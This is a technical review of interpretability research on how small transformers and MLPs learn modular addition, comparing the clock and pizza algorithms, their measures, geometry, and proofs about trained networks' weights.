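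The team also found something in the embedding that the basic pizza does not include. Each of Model A's three main circles had a second circle at twice the frequency, which they called an accompanying pizza. Numbers that are nearly opposite on the main circle are close together on the accompanying one. The midpoint on the accompanying circle is already in the direction w_k(a + b), so the network doesn't need to double the angle. Its contribution to the logits is

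−cos(w_k(a − b)) · cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

When the points for a and b are nearly opposite, w_k(a − b) is close to half a turn and −cos(w_k(a − b)) is close to 1, so this term raises the right answer's logit where the main pizza is weakest. When a = b, the term is −1 and lowers that logit, but the main pizza is strongest there. The formula explained about 97% to 98% of the variance in the logits when the team kept only an accompanying circle.

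By the end of training, these extra circles added little to Model A's accuracy. Removing them lowered it from 100% to 99.7%, and on their own they gave the right answer for only 16.7% of pairs. The team suspects that accompanying pizzas form early and cover the gaps in the main ones, and that weight decay then shrinks them. One snapshot of another network, taken after 600 epochs, supports this. Removing an accompanying circle lowered that network's accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%, a larger loss than in the finished Model A.

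Accuracy may understate the effect of the extra waves. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with uniform attention and found that in about 84% of the neurons, the second-strongest wave had twice the frequency of the strongest. They also split ReLU into two halves, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. In their network with clock-like logits, the contribution from the |x|/2 half fitted the pizza formula at 99% and the clock formula at 85%. The accompanying term needs no absolute values, so it reaches the logits through the x/2 half and evens out the dependence on a − b. Yip and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.01, which may be why the extra waves remained influential in their network. Neither set of experiments tests that explanation directly.

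### Two measures for telling the methods apart

Isolating circles by hand is slow, so Zhong and colleagues introduced two measures that they could calculate automatically for large numbers of networks.

Gradient symmetricity compares how small changes to a's embedding and the same changes to b's affect a logit. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding lists how much the logit changes when each of the embedding's 128 numbers changes slightly. The team calculated the gradients of c's logit with respect to a's and b's embeddings, then took the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Gradient symmetricity is the average of this cosine over 100 randomly chosen combinations of a, b and c. If a network adds the embeddings before doing anything else, the same change to either one has the same effect, so the two gradients are equal and the average is 1. For the pure clock formula,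 the cosine is cos(w_k(a − b)), which averages to 0 over all pairs.

Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on the difference a − b. The team grouped the input pairs by this difference, calculated the logit's standard deviation within each group, and divided the average of these by the standard deviation over all pairs. In a pure pizza, all pairs with the same difference have the same logit, so the result is 0. If the logit varies independently of a − b, the result is close to 1.

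| | Pure pizza | Model A | Model B | Pure clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 100% | 99.37% | 33.36% | 0% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0 | 0.17 | 0.85 | undefined |

Model A is close to a pure pizza on both measures, while Model B is further from a pure clock, at least in its gradients. Distance irrelevance has no value for a pure clock because the right answer always gets the same logit, so there is no variation to measure. In a real clock network, it measures variation that the clock account does not predict. When the team isolated circles in Model B, they were surprised that the right answer's logit varied with a + b. They suspect that the output weights give some answers slightly higher logits than others.

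Distance irrelevance was typically 0 to 0.4 for pizzas and 0.4 to 1 for clocks. When the two measures disagreed, the team used low distance irrelevance to identify a pizza and high gradient symmetricity to rule out a clock. But high distance irrelevance is weak evidence for a clock, since several pizzas can add up to logits that hardly depend on a − b, as in the example modulo 7.

Results from networks without attention are another reason to be cautious about distance irrelevance. When Zhong and colleagues fed the two embeddings side by side into a single layer of neurons, distance irrelevance was generally very high, even though these networks lack the multiplication in the attention heads that defines Model B. Adding the embeddings first gave more pizza-like results, and a second layer of neurons made them more pizza-like still. Using separate embeddings for a and b made little difference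 as long as the network added them. The measure therefore depends strongly on how a network combines its inputs.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, calculated both measures for new networks modulo 59, using every combination of a, b and c for gradient symmetricity instead of a sample of 100. Gradient symmetricity separated uniform from learned attention better than distance irrelevance did, but the two groups overlapped substantially and neither measure could always tell them apart. They trained on 90% of the pairs with much weaker weight decay, so this doesn't contradict the values for Models A and B. It does mean that the type of attention alone is not a reliable guide to what either measure will show. (They go further and argue that the two architectures learn the same algorithm.)

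### Turning the attention up gradually

Models A and B are two extremes. To study the range between them, Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate, a number from 0 to 1 that mixes learned and fixed attention weights:

weight used = rate × learned weight + (1 − rate) × 1.

At a rate of 0 all attention weights equal 1, which gives Model A, and at a rate of 1 the network has ordinary attention, like Model B. The team trained many one-layer transformers at random attention rates. In one set of runs the width (the length of the embedding vectors) was 128 for all networks, and in another it varied from 32 to 512.

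Among networks with circular embeddings and perfect accuracy, both measures changed sharply as the attention rate rose. Below a certain rate nearly all networks looked like pizzas, and above it nearly all looked like clocks. In wider networks the switch came at a higher attention rate, and the boundary was nearly straight when the team plotted the rate against the width. Their explanation is that extra width helps the linear layers more than attention, because a wider layer can carry more information but each attention weight is still a single number. They did not test this explanation separately.

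The trend suggested that a wide enough network might learn the pizza even with ordinary attention. The team therefore trained transformers with a width of 1,024 at an attention rate of 1, and after several tries found one with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. Learned attention makes the clock possible but doesn't guarantee it. Because it took several tries to find this network, the example doesn't show how often wide networks learn the pizza.

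The switch also appeared when the team added an "=" to the input, gave a and b separate embeddings, or replaced ReLU with GELU, a smoother function. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one detail of their setup.

Some networks near the boundary had intermediate values. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these may be hybrids that use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed may be one of them. At three of its five key frequencies, including 14, the neurons receive sums of waves, the kind of input the pizza uses. But a pure pizza doesn't fit the measurements. If the neurons computed m cos(w_14(a + b)), a plain cos(w_14(a + b)) could explain at most about 81% of the variance in the corresponding pattern, and Nanda's team measured 93.2%. If these frequencies do use the pizza, something else in the network must even out much of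 the dependence on a − b.

A network can also change its behaviour during training. In one network with learned attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared in the logits early on and gradually disappeared. This was reported for only one run, so it may not be the usual route to a clock.

### Networks without circles

The results on the attention rate come from a minority of the networks, because Zhong and colleagues excluded those whose embeddings were not circular enough. They measured how much of each of the first four principal components a single wave could account for, and averaged the four values to get the network's circularity. They kept only networks that scored at least 99.5%. Models A and B both scored about 99.8%. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers met the requirement, although the others also reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs. In the other networks, they found principal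 components that arranged the numbers along a line or along looping three-dimensional curves, like those traced when each coordinate oscillates at a different frequency. They left these networks for later work.

Non-circular embeddings were more common at low attention rates. This matters for the switch because filtering them out removes more networks from the low end of the range. The plots show which method is more common among circular networks at each attention rate, but not what share of all successful networks uses either one. When the team restored the excluded networks, the pattern became noisier.

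Some of the circles may be missing only because of how the embeddings were plotted. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* repeats the plots and adds a Fourier transform of each principal component. The non-circular curves appeared where the components on the two axes had different frequencies. Plotting a wave of frequency 8 against one of frequency 35 gives a tangle of loops, even if the embedding contains a perfect circle at each frequency. The paper presents this as the answer to all of Zhong and colleagues' open questions about non-circular embeddings.

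That explanation accounts for how the plots look but does not fully account for the 34.31%. Circularity scores each principal component separately, so a pure wave gets the full score whatever the other components contain. A network fails the test only if some of its components are not pure waves, which can happen even when all the circles are present. If two circles are about equally strong, the principal components can mix them, and each then contains two frequencies. Ding and colleagues found that principal components match the circles only loosely and that a Fourier transform shows the circles more clearly. A circularity test based on the Fourier transform might therefore classify many of the excluded networks as circular, but the published figures don't show how many.

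Other networks may really lack circles. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that trained embeddings formed either circles or grids, and that networks with circles were consistently more accurate on unseen pairs. Among the networks without circles, those with more irregular grids were less accurate. But Zhong and colleagues' non-circular networks made no errors, so poor generalisation cannot explain their lack of circles. Which algorithm they use is an open question. It matters more for deeper networks, because only 9.95% of two-layer transformers, 11.55% of three-layer transformers and 6.08% of four-layer transformers had circular embeddings.

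## Surveying hundreds of networks: are clock and pizza one algorithm?

Zhong and colleagues distinguished clocks from pizzas mainly by their embeddings, gradients and logits, and studied the neurons of only one network in detail. Two papers from 2025 start with the neurons. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of a more general algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a team that includes everyone who wrote the earlier paper, go further and conclude that networks with learned attention and networks with uniform attention use the same algorithm, and that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

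Both papers defend the universality hypothesis, which says that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar internal mechanisms. If it holds, what researchers learn from one network applies to others. The clock and the pizza looked like a counterexample, because two nearly identical networks had learned the same task from the same data in different ways. Moisescu-Pareja's team worried that if this happens with modular addition, a large language model could contain many unrelated mechanisms for a single task.

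### Neurons that add two waves

Both teams run a trained network on all p² input pairs and record each neuron's pre-activation, the weighted sum it forms before applying the ReLU. This gives one table per neuron, and a Fourier transform of the table shows the neuron's main frequency. They then group the neurons that share a main frequency. If a group has 100 neurons, each input pair produces 100 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in 100-dimensional space. With p = 59 there are 3,481 such points, and the teams study the shape they form.

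The answer depends on what single neurons do. McCracken and colleagues define a simple neuron as one whose pre-activation is

cos(w_k a + φ) + cos(w_k b + φ′),

a wave in a plus a wave in b, with the same frequency but possibly different phases. Its effect on the logits is also a wave, with phase φ + φ′. For example, a simple neuron that responds most strongly to a = 10 and b = 20 gives the most support to the answer 30. Yip and colleagues had found a special case of this in networks with uniform attention, where φ and φ′ are equal. The phase of each neuron's output wave was almost exactly twice the phase of its input wave.

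McCracken's team looked for simple neurons in plain MLPs and in transformers with uniform and learned attention, all with one to four layers. They trained ten networks for each combination of ten learning rates and a range of weight decays, fitted the formula to the first-layer neurons, and replaced the neurons with the fits. A combination passed only if all ten networks still had perfect accuracy. A large share of the combinations passed for every architecture, which is much stronger evidence that the neurons are simple than a close fit alone.

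The formula works best in wide networks. With 512 neurons, many neurons also had a weaker second frequency, which faded as the team increased the width to 16,384. In one set of MLPs, about a quarter of the runs contained some neurons that mixed several multiples of one frequency, but removing them hardly affected accuracy in the one network where the team tried it. The formula also applies mainly to first layers. The transformers' later layers contained neurons that follow a wave in a + b, and mixtures of the two kinds.

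These results and the formula of Nanda and colleagues can both correctly describe the same neuron, even though the formula includes products of waves. Nanda and colleagues fitted it to the neurons' activity after the ReLU, which creates products from sums.

### Exact and approximate remainders

McCracken's team compares what the groups do together to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If a modulus is a product of factors that have no common divisor, a number's remainders for the separate factors determine its remainder for the whole modulus. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, so we can add 45 and 56 modulo 91 by working modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately. The remainders of 45 are 3 and 6, and those of 56 are 0 and 4, so the sum has remainders 3 and 10. The numbers with remainder 3 modulo 7 are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. Those with remainder 10 modulo 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91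 on both lists is 10, which is the right answer because 45 + 56 = 101 = 91 + 10.

Each of these lists is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder. A wave can pick out a coset. With modulus 66, the wave cos(w_11 a) repeats every six numbers, so it equals 1 at every multiple of 6. A prime modulus can't be split evenly in this way, but a wave can still come close. With modulus 67, the same wave equals 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6 and 0.982 at 12. The team calls a set of numbers an approximate coset if a wave has nearly the same value at all of them. Formally, let d be the number for which k × d has remainder 1 modulo p. An approximate coset then consists of c, c ± d, c ± 2d and so on, up to some limit in each direction. These numbers are neighbours on the circle of frequency k, so an approximate coset is an arc of that circle.

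In the approximate version of the theorem, each frequency narrows the answer down to an arc, and the network combines several frequencies to find the answer that all the arcs share. Zhong and colleagues' Model A, for example, had main circles with frequencies 3, 17 and 44 modulo 59. Suppose that the inputs are 24 and 45, so that the right answer is 10, and that each frequency rules out every answer c for which cos(w_k(a + b − c)) is below 0.5:

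| Frequencies | Answers that remain |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7 to 13, 27 to 32, 47 to 52 |
| 3 and 17 | 7, 10, 13, 27, 31, 48, 52 |
| 3, 17 and 44 | 10 |

A real network adds the scores without applying a cut-off. With equal weights, the right answer scores 3, and the next-highest answers, 30 and 49, each score about 1.94.

The example also shows why a few frequencies are enough. A randomly chosen frequency has a probability of about 0.31 of failing to rule out a given wrong answer. Of the 58 wrong answers, one frequency leaves 18 on average, two leave 5.6, three leave 1.7 and four leave 0.5. Each extra frequency removes the same proportion, so the number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus p, doubling when p is squared.

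McCracken's team derives a formula for this. Suppose a network adds m waves of equal strength with random frequencies. With a probability of at least ρ, the right answer leads every other answer by more than δm if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For ρ = ½ and δ ≈ 0.156, the condition becomes m > ln p, which is 4.1 for p = 59 and 4.7 for p = 113. This roughly matches the three to five frequencies in most trained networks, although other choices of ρ and δ would give different numbers. The team presents the formula as a theorem, but it is better to treat it as an estimate, because the derivation approximates the cosine by a parabola, which overstates the right answer's lead.

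They also counted the frequencies in trained networks for moduli from 3 to 4,999, and a logarithmic curve fitted the counts well. But they lowered the learning rate and weight decay as the modulus grew, so the modulus wasn't the only thing that changed. MLPs with one layer of neurons and no embedding instead learn every possible frequency. Adding an embedding or a second layer reduces the number to a handful, and the team doesn't know why.

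The comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is harder to test. If networks use something like the theorem, one might expect them to prefer exact cosets when the modulus is composite. With modulus 66 they did, which the team considers strong evidence for its account. With modulus 91, 100,000 MLPs showed no such preference, which the team considers strong evidence that networks treat prime and composite moduli alike. If both results support the account, it is unclear what result would count against it.

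The account is also very general, because the proof that a neuron is active on an approximate coset requires little more than that the neuron follows a wave. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a standard search method that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they say that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can carry it out. So the account describes what the clock and the pizza have in common, but it leaves open whether networks use both.

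### Discs and tori

Moisescu-Pareja's team addresses that question by working out what shape a group of simple neurons can produce. With A and B for the angles w_k a and w_k b, the pre-activation of a simple neuron is

cos φ cos A − sin φ sin A + cos φ′ cos B − sin φ′ sin B.

Whatever the phases are, this is a weighted sum of the four numbers cos A, sin A, cos B and sin B. The first two give a's position on one circle, and the other two give b's position on another. Together, the positions for all pairs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

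If φ and φ′ are equal, the expression simplifies to

cos φ (cos A + cos B) − sin φ (sin A + sin B).

At that frequency, the neurons now receive only two numbers about a and b, which are twice the coordinates of their midpoint. The points for all pairs lie on a disc, as in the pizza. Adding the coordinates for a to those for b projects the torus onto this disc.

The team proved that a group of simple neurons with random phases almost surely forms a disc if the two phases, φ and φ′, are equal in every neuron, and a torus otherwise. Trained networks can fall between a disc and a torus. The share of a simple neuron's variance that lies outside the disc is sin²((φ − φ′)/2), which is 1% when the phases differ by about 11 degrees. When the two phases are unrelated, the average share is one half, and the variance is spread evenly over four directions.

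If attention carried out the clock's multiplication, the neurons would instead receive cos(A + B) and sin(A + B), and all pairs would lie on a circle. The team remarks that this can't happen under the theorem's assumptions, but those assumptions exclude it from the start, since a simple neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b and contains no products. Only measurements can show whether trained networks use the clock.

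Those measurements are more informative for networks with learned attention, which may or may not form a disc. An MLP that receives the sum of two circular embeddings has to form one, because the sum contains only their midpoint.

### The shapes in trained networks

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Zhong and colleagues' example of a pizza (Model A) and of a clock (Model B), and examined one group of neurons in each. In both networks, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in the pre-activations. Two components would also be enough for the circle expected of a clock, but the points filled a disc, with some pairs close to the centre, where a clock would have none. The neurons in Model B were also most active when a and b were close together, a pattern that Zhong and colleagues had associated with the pizza. For comparison, in an MLP that receives the two embeddings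 side by side, the variance was split about equally among four components, as expected for a torus.

The team then surveyed many more networks with one layer of neurons. For each neuron, they recorded the input pair that activated it most, which reveals its two phases. After they rescaled the inputs so that every neuron had frequency 1, neurons with equal phases were most active where a = b. They compared the resulting distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions and larger the more they differ:

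| Architectures compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| Uniform attention and learned attention | 0.034 |
| MLP with summed embeddings and uniform attention | 0.097 |
| MLP with summed embeddings and learned attention | 0.124 |
| MLP with embeddings side by side and learned attention | 0.172 |
| MLP with embeddings side by side and uniform attention | 0.199 |
| The two MLPs | 0.289 |

A figure caption in the paper gives the first distance as 0.0237, and the team doesn't explain the discrepancy. With either value, the two kinds of attention resemble each other much more than they resemble either MLP. The difference between the two kinds of attention is small but statistically significant.

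The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the survey. The main text describes 703 networks across the four architectures, while two passages in the appendix give 703 networks for each architecture, or 2,812 in total. The larger number is more likely to be right, because the appendix is more specific and the team elsewhere mentions thousands of trained networks.

The team calculated Betti numbers for deeper networks. These count a shape's separate pieces, independent loops and enclosed cavities, in that order, and don't change when the shape is stretched or bent. A disc has the numbers 1, 0, 0, a circle 1, 1, 0 and a torus 1, 2, 1. The team trained 100 networks of each architecture with one, two and three layers. In the first layer, networks with learned attention, uniform attention or an MLP with summed embeddings mostly produced discs, while the MLP with embeddings side by side produced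 a torus. From the second layer on, the networks that had mostly produced discs had discs or circles, and the other MLP went directly from a torus to a circle. Networks with learned attention had fewer discs in their later layers than networks with uniform attention.

Betti numbers are a blunt tool for comparing the clock with the pizza at the logits. There, a pure clock gives a circle and a pizza gives a broad ring with a small hole, and these two shapes have the same Betti numbers. (When the software reported a disc at the logits, the team checked some cases by hand and found that it had missed a small hole.)

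### Whether the clock occurs in practice

The workshop abstract *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, states that clock and pizza circuits are "topologically and geometrically equivalent". This can't be true of the two methods as Zhong and colleagues defined them, because a circle has a hole and a disc doesn't. The measurements instead support the claim that networks labelled as clocks contain discs.

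That finding is important even though it concerns only the neurons' inputs. If a group of neurons receives only the midpoint, its contribution to the logits shrinks as the midpoint approaches the centre, which is the sign Zhong and colleagues used to identify a pizza. So a pure disc before the ReLU implies a pizza after it, at least for one frequency and neurons with negligible offsets.

However, the discs in networks with learned attention are not quite pure. Moisescu-Pareja's team reports that some first-layer neurons in these networks, and only in these, combine the simple formula with a wave in a + b, which requires multiplication by the attention heads. The team describes attention as a weak source of nonlinearity.

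A term that is weak before the ReLU can have a much larger effect after it. Suppose a wave in a + b makes up 1% of the variance in a group's pre-activations. It already has the form used in the logits, so it passes directly through the x/2 half of the ReLU. The disc's waves go through the |x|/2 half, which converts only part of them into a wave in a + b. If the neurons' phases are evenly spread and the output weights match them, then for a typical pair the 1% term adds about a quarter as much to the right answer's logit as the disc does. For pairs almost opposite each other on the circle, it adds more than the disc. The weak waves at doubled frequencies had a similar effect in Yip and colleagues' network.

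Findings about Model B conflict. Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of its embedding and found that its accuracy was independent of a − b, as the clock predicts. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a disc in the same network and concluded that its logits must depend on a − b. The first experiment changes the input to the whole network, including the attention heads, while the second examines one group of neurons in the unchanged network. This difference may explain the conflict, but neither paper reconciles the findings.

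The survey also omits the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. That network isn't a pure clock either, but two of its attention heads visibly multiply waves, so "does not occur" is too strong.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, the same researchers, are more cautious in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*. They write that both architectures contain both elements, with pizza neurons in the first layer and clock-like waves in later layers and the logits. This description fits the data better, and it makes the disagreement partly one about names. Every successful network with circular embeddings must get from the positions of a and b to something close to the position of a + b, and the clock and the pizza differ in how they do this.

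Moisescu-Pareja's team suggests universality may mean that networks learn either one common shape or a linear projection of it. This must be true for simple neurons, because their pre-activations are always weighted sums of the torus's four coordinates. Universality would be more substantial if separately trained networks also computed answers from those shapes in the same way.

### Why the older measures differ

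Zhong and colleagues' two measures, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, gave very different values for Models A and B, which is surprising if both kinds of attention lead to nearly the same discs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues think this is because the measures mostly detect whether the phases φ and φ′ differ. The MLPs with summed embeddings, where the phases are equal, were at the pizza end of both measures, while the MLPs with embeddings side by side were at the clock end.

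Networks with learned attention were spread between these extremes. According to the team, a network's position depends on how far its neurons separate their two phases and on how well its frequencies complement one another. Uniform attention makes the phases harder to separate, so networks with uniform attention were closer to the pizza end.

This explains the two MLPs well, but it doesn't work for Model B. More than 99% of the variance in the group the team examined lies in the disc, so the phases of its neurons can differ by only about 11 degrees on average. If the gradients came only through these waves, gradient symmetricity would be close to 100%, but Zhong and colleagues measured 33%. Gradients also depend on how the attention weights respond to small changes in the embeddings, including changes in directions where the trained embeddings don't vary. If this explains the low value,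 the measure detects a real difference between the networks that the discs don't show.

The survey's own figures also suggest that a difference remains. The maximum mean discrepancy between uniform and learned attention was 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, which the team's table lists as a very strong difference, and 0.208 for distance irrelevance. Yet the team concludes that the two kinds of attention are "very close to each other under all metrics". The same passage describes both as "far from vector addition", although the main text groups them with the MLP that adds its embeddings.

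### Training settings and later work

The teams' training settings differed in more than the amount of data. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used small batches, and where Zhong and colleagues used weight decay, they used an L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the weights to the loss. Their penalties were tiny, but they aren't directly comparable with the weight decay values, because the two methods have different effects with the optimisers these teams used.

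Moisescu-Pareja's team also trained the networks with learned attention at three times the learning rate and 25 times the penalty used for those with uniform attention. Comparing the two groups therefore doesn't isolate the effect of attention. The different settings could have made the groups look more alike or less alike than they would have under equal conditions.

They can't explain the disc in Model B, because Zhong and colleagues trained that network themselves. McCracken's team also found simple neurons across a wide range of learning rates and weight decays. The surveys largely leave out training with little data, where grokking is most pronounced. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on only 30% of the pairs, and that network has the clearest evidence of multiplication in the attention heads. It is not known whether the small training set has anything to do with this.

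Later work has not settled on one view. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026), a study of modular multiplication, cites Zhong and colleagues for showing that several algorithms exist for modular addition. In the same overview, Nguyen credits the Chinese Remainder account with unifying all of them.

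## Proofs about finished networks

A formula can fit a network's logits closely without explaining why it fits. A proof derives the output for every possible pair of inputs from a description of the weights. It must cover every step, including the one inside the neurons, which Nanda's and Zhong's teams had checked only by running their networks on every pair.

Testing a small network on every input, which modulo 59 means 3,481 pairs, is enough to prove it correct. Such a derivation adds an explanation of why the network is correct and shows which properties of the weights this depends on. It applies to a trained network only as far as the trained weights have those properties, so researchers have to measure them as well.

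### Why the output phase is twice the input phase

The algebra is simplest for a network with one layer of neurons that square their input instead of applying ReLU. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave explicit weights that make such a network add modulo p.

Take a neuron whose weights for both inputs follow a wave of frequency k with phase φ. As before, A and B stand for the angles w_k a and w_k b, and C now stands for w_k c. The neuron receives

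cos(A + φ) + cos(B + φ) = 2 cos((A − B)/2) cos((A + B)/2 + φ).

Squaring this doubles the angle in the last factor, because 2 cos² t = 1 + cos 2t. The result is

2 cos²((A − B)/2) · (1 + cos(A + B + 2φ)).

The angle A + B that the network needs is now there, but it comes with a phase of 2φ. If the output weights follow cos(C + 2φ), they have the same phase, and multiplying the two waves produces a term in which the phases cancel. The neuron's contribution to the logit of c is

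cos²((A − B)/2) · [cos(A + B − C) + 2 cos(C + 2φ) + cos(A + B + C + 4φ)].

The term cos(A + B − C) is largest at the right answer and is the same for every neuron of this frequency. The other two terms in the brackets depend on φ, and they add up to zero over a group of neurons whose phases are evenly spread round the circle. Three neurons a third of a turn apart are enough. The average over the group is

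cos²(w_k(a − b)/2) · cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

which is the pizza formula with a square in place of the absolute value. If the output phases were unrelated to the input phases, the useful term would cancel along with the rest.

To see what happens when a network uses every frequency, it helps to rewrite the average as

½ cos(A + B − C) + ¼ cos(2A − C) + ¼ cos(2B − C).

Adding up cos(w_k z) over all (p − 1)/2 frequencies gives (p − 1)/2 if z is a multiple of p, and −½ otherwise. The logits are therefore −½ for most answers. At c = a + b the logit is higher by p/4, and at c = 2a and c = 2b it is higher by p/8. With p = 7, the pairs (3, 5) and (2, 6) give these logits:

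| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.5 | 0.375 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.375 |
| (2, 6) | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | −0.5 |

The right answer, 1, leads by the same margin for both pairs. Each pair also has two false peaks. The other answers get −0.5, and measured from that level, the false peaks are half as high as the true one. If a and b are equal, all three peaks coincide at the right answer.

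Gromov's solution has no false peaks, because each neuron has separate phases φ₁ and φ₂ for the two inputs and an output phase of φ₁ + φ₂. The wave in 2a then has a phase of 2φ₁, which no longer matches the output phase, so it cancels across the group. Only cos(A + B − C) remains, with no dependence on a − b. This is the clock formula, although the network does not multiply anything before the neurons. Separate phases produce the torus described in the last section and equal phases produce the disc, so the false peaks come from using the same weights for both inputs.

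Gromov chose the phases at random, so the unwanted waves cancel only approximately, and accuracy improves as the network gets wider. The same weights work with ReLU, but reaching 100% accuracy takes more neurons. The weights can be adapted to any task of the form f(a) + g(b) modulo p, such as a² + b², but Gromov found no formula for the weights for multiplication.

In networks that Gromov trained, the difference between φ₁ + φ₂ and the output phase clustered around zero, more tightly with AdamW than with plain gradient descent. The trained networks needed fewer neurons than the random-phase solution, because training adjusts the phases so that they cancel better. Yip and colleagues object that Gromov showed only that the weights are roughly single-frequency, which doesn't rule out a different algorithm. They overlook the phase measurements, but even those don't show how much the remaining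 deviations affect the logits.

### A majority vote among neurons

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied the case with equal phases in more detail and also analysed how training produces the waves. Their main network has 512 ReLU neurons, applies the same weights to both inputs and adds modulo 23. They trained it on all 529 pairs, so the experiment is evidence about the finished solution but not about performance on unseen pairs.

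Each neuron's input and output weights followed waves of a single frequency, with an output phase twice the input phase. Within each frequency, the phases were spread almost evenly around the circle. All 11 possible frequencies occurred, as McCracken's team found in networks with one layer of neurons and no embedding.

He and colleagues describe the computation as a majority vote. A single neuron can't compute the sum because its output weights are fixed. It always favours the same answers c, those for which w_k c is close to −2φ, and the inputs change only how strongly it favours them. The network gets the right answer by adding up many such votes.

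For this to work exactly, the neurons have to be diverse in two ways. Every frequency needs the same number of neurons, N, and the phases within each frequency have to be symmetric enough for the waves with 2φ and 4φ to cancel. The team also assumes that all neurons have the same strength, s. They prove that, under these conditions, a network of squared neurons has exactly the logits derived above, multiplied by sN. They call the result a flawed indicator function. A perfect indicator would be 1 at the right answer and 0 everywhere else, but this one also has two false peaks. For 17 + 9 modulo 23, the right answer is 3 and the false peaks are at 11 and 18.

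The correct answer's logit exceeds the false peaks by sNp/8. When the network turns its logits into probabilities, the total error is at most p · exp(−sNp/8), so the false peaks hardly matter once the weights are large enough.

The proof covers neurons that square their input, but the trained network used ReLU. To see how much this matters, the team replaced the ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x² and x⁴, but fell to about 4% with x and x³, which is chance level for 23 answers. The symmetry of the phases explains this. Two neurons whose phases are half a turn apart receive opposite inputs but have the same output weights, so their outputs cancel if the function is odd, like x³, and add if it is even, like x². ReLU is the sum of x/2 and |x|/2, and the x/2 parts cancel, so only the |x|/2 parts contribute to the result.

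The x/2 half sometimes matters, as the waves at doubled frequencies in Yip and colleagues' transformers show. Replacing the square with an absolute value also shrinks the false peaks from half the height of the true peak to about a third when p is large. The theorem therefore gives the general shape of the ReLU network's logits but not their exact values.

He and colleagues also tested what happens when the conditions fail, using networks of 128 neurons with weights set by formula. Fewer frequencies gave a much higher loss:

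| Frequencies used | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1.64 | 0.60 | 0.029 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The number of neurons does not seem to be fixed in this comparison, although the paper presents it as fixed. For squared neurons and p = 23, the formula gives a loss of 1.64 if the single frequency keeps only its own share of the 128 neurons, which is 11 or 12. If all 128 used that frequency, the loss would be about 0.55. Using every frequency is still far better, but part of the gap in the table seems to come from having more neurons.

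Restricting the phases to a fifth of a turn also raised the loss, to 4.82, which is worse than the 3.14 of a uniform guess. However, the loss was lower when the phases covered 0.6 of a turn (1.2 × 10⁻⁹) than when they covered 0.8 (3.5 × 10⁻⁷). Squared neurons half a turn apart are identical, so half a turn already contains every distinct neuron, and covering 0.8 of a turn leaves a larger imbalance than covering 0.6.

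### Why the weights are waves

All these derivations assume the weights are already waves. Other weights also fit every pair, including some that mix many frequencies in each neuron. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), Morwani, Edelman and colleagues asked why trained networks end up with waves instead.

Their answer is based on the margin. For one pair of inputs, the margin is the correct logit minus the highest wrong logit, and the network's margin is the smallest value over all pairs. Larger weights give a larger margin, so the comparison is between networks whose weights have the same total size. By an earlier theorem, if the training loss includes a penalty on the size of the weights, the networks with the lowest loss approach the largest possible margin as the penalty becomes very small.

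The result depends on how one measures size. Morwani and colleagues use the L₂,₃ norm. For each neuron, they take the square root of the sum of its squared input and output weights, then cube the result. They then add the cubes for all neurons and take the cube root.

Their theorem covers networks with one layer of squared neurons and separate weights for a and b. It assumes at least 4(p − 1) neurons (448 for p = 113) and a training set of all p² pairs. Under these conditions, the largest possible margin is √(2/27) / (√p (p − 1)). In every network that reaches this margin, each active neuron has a single frequency, its output phase is the sum of its two input phases, and every frequency occurs somewhere in the network. Gromov had written down neurons of this kind. All wrong answers get the same logit, so there are no false peaks.

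A neuron contributes most to the margin when it uses a single frequency. Averaged over all pairs, its contribution is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in the weights for a, b and c. If a neuron divides its weights equally between two frequencies while keeping its length the same, each strength falls to 1/√2 of what it was. Each product then falls to about 0.354 of the single-frequency value, and the two together come to only about 0.707.

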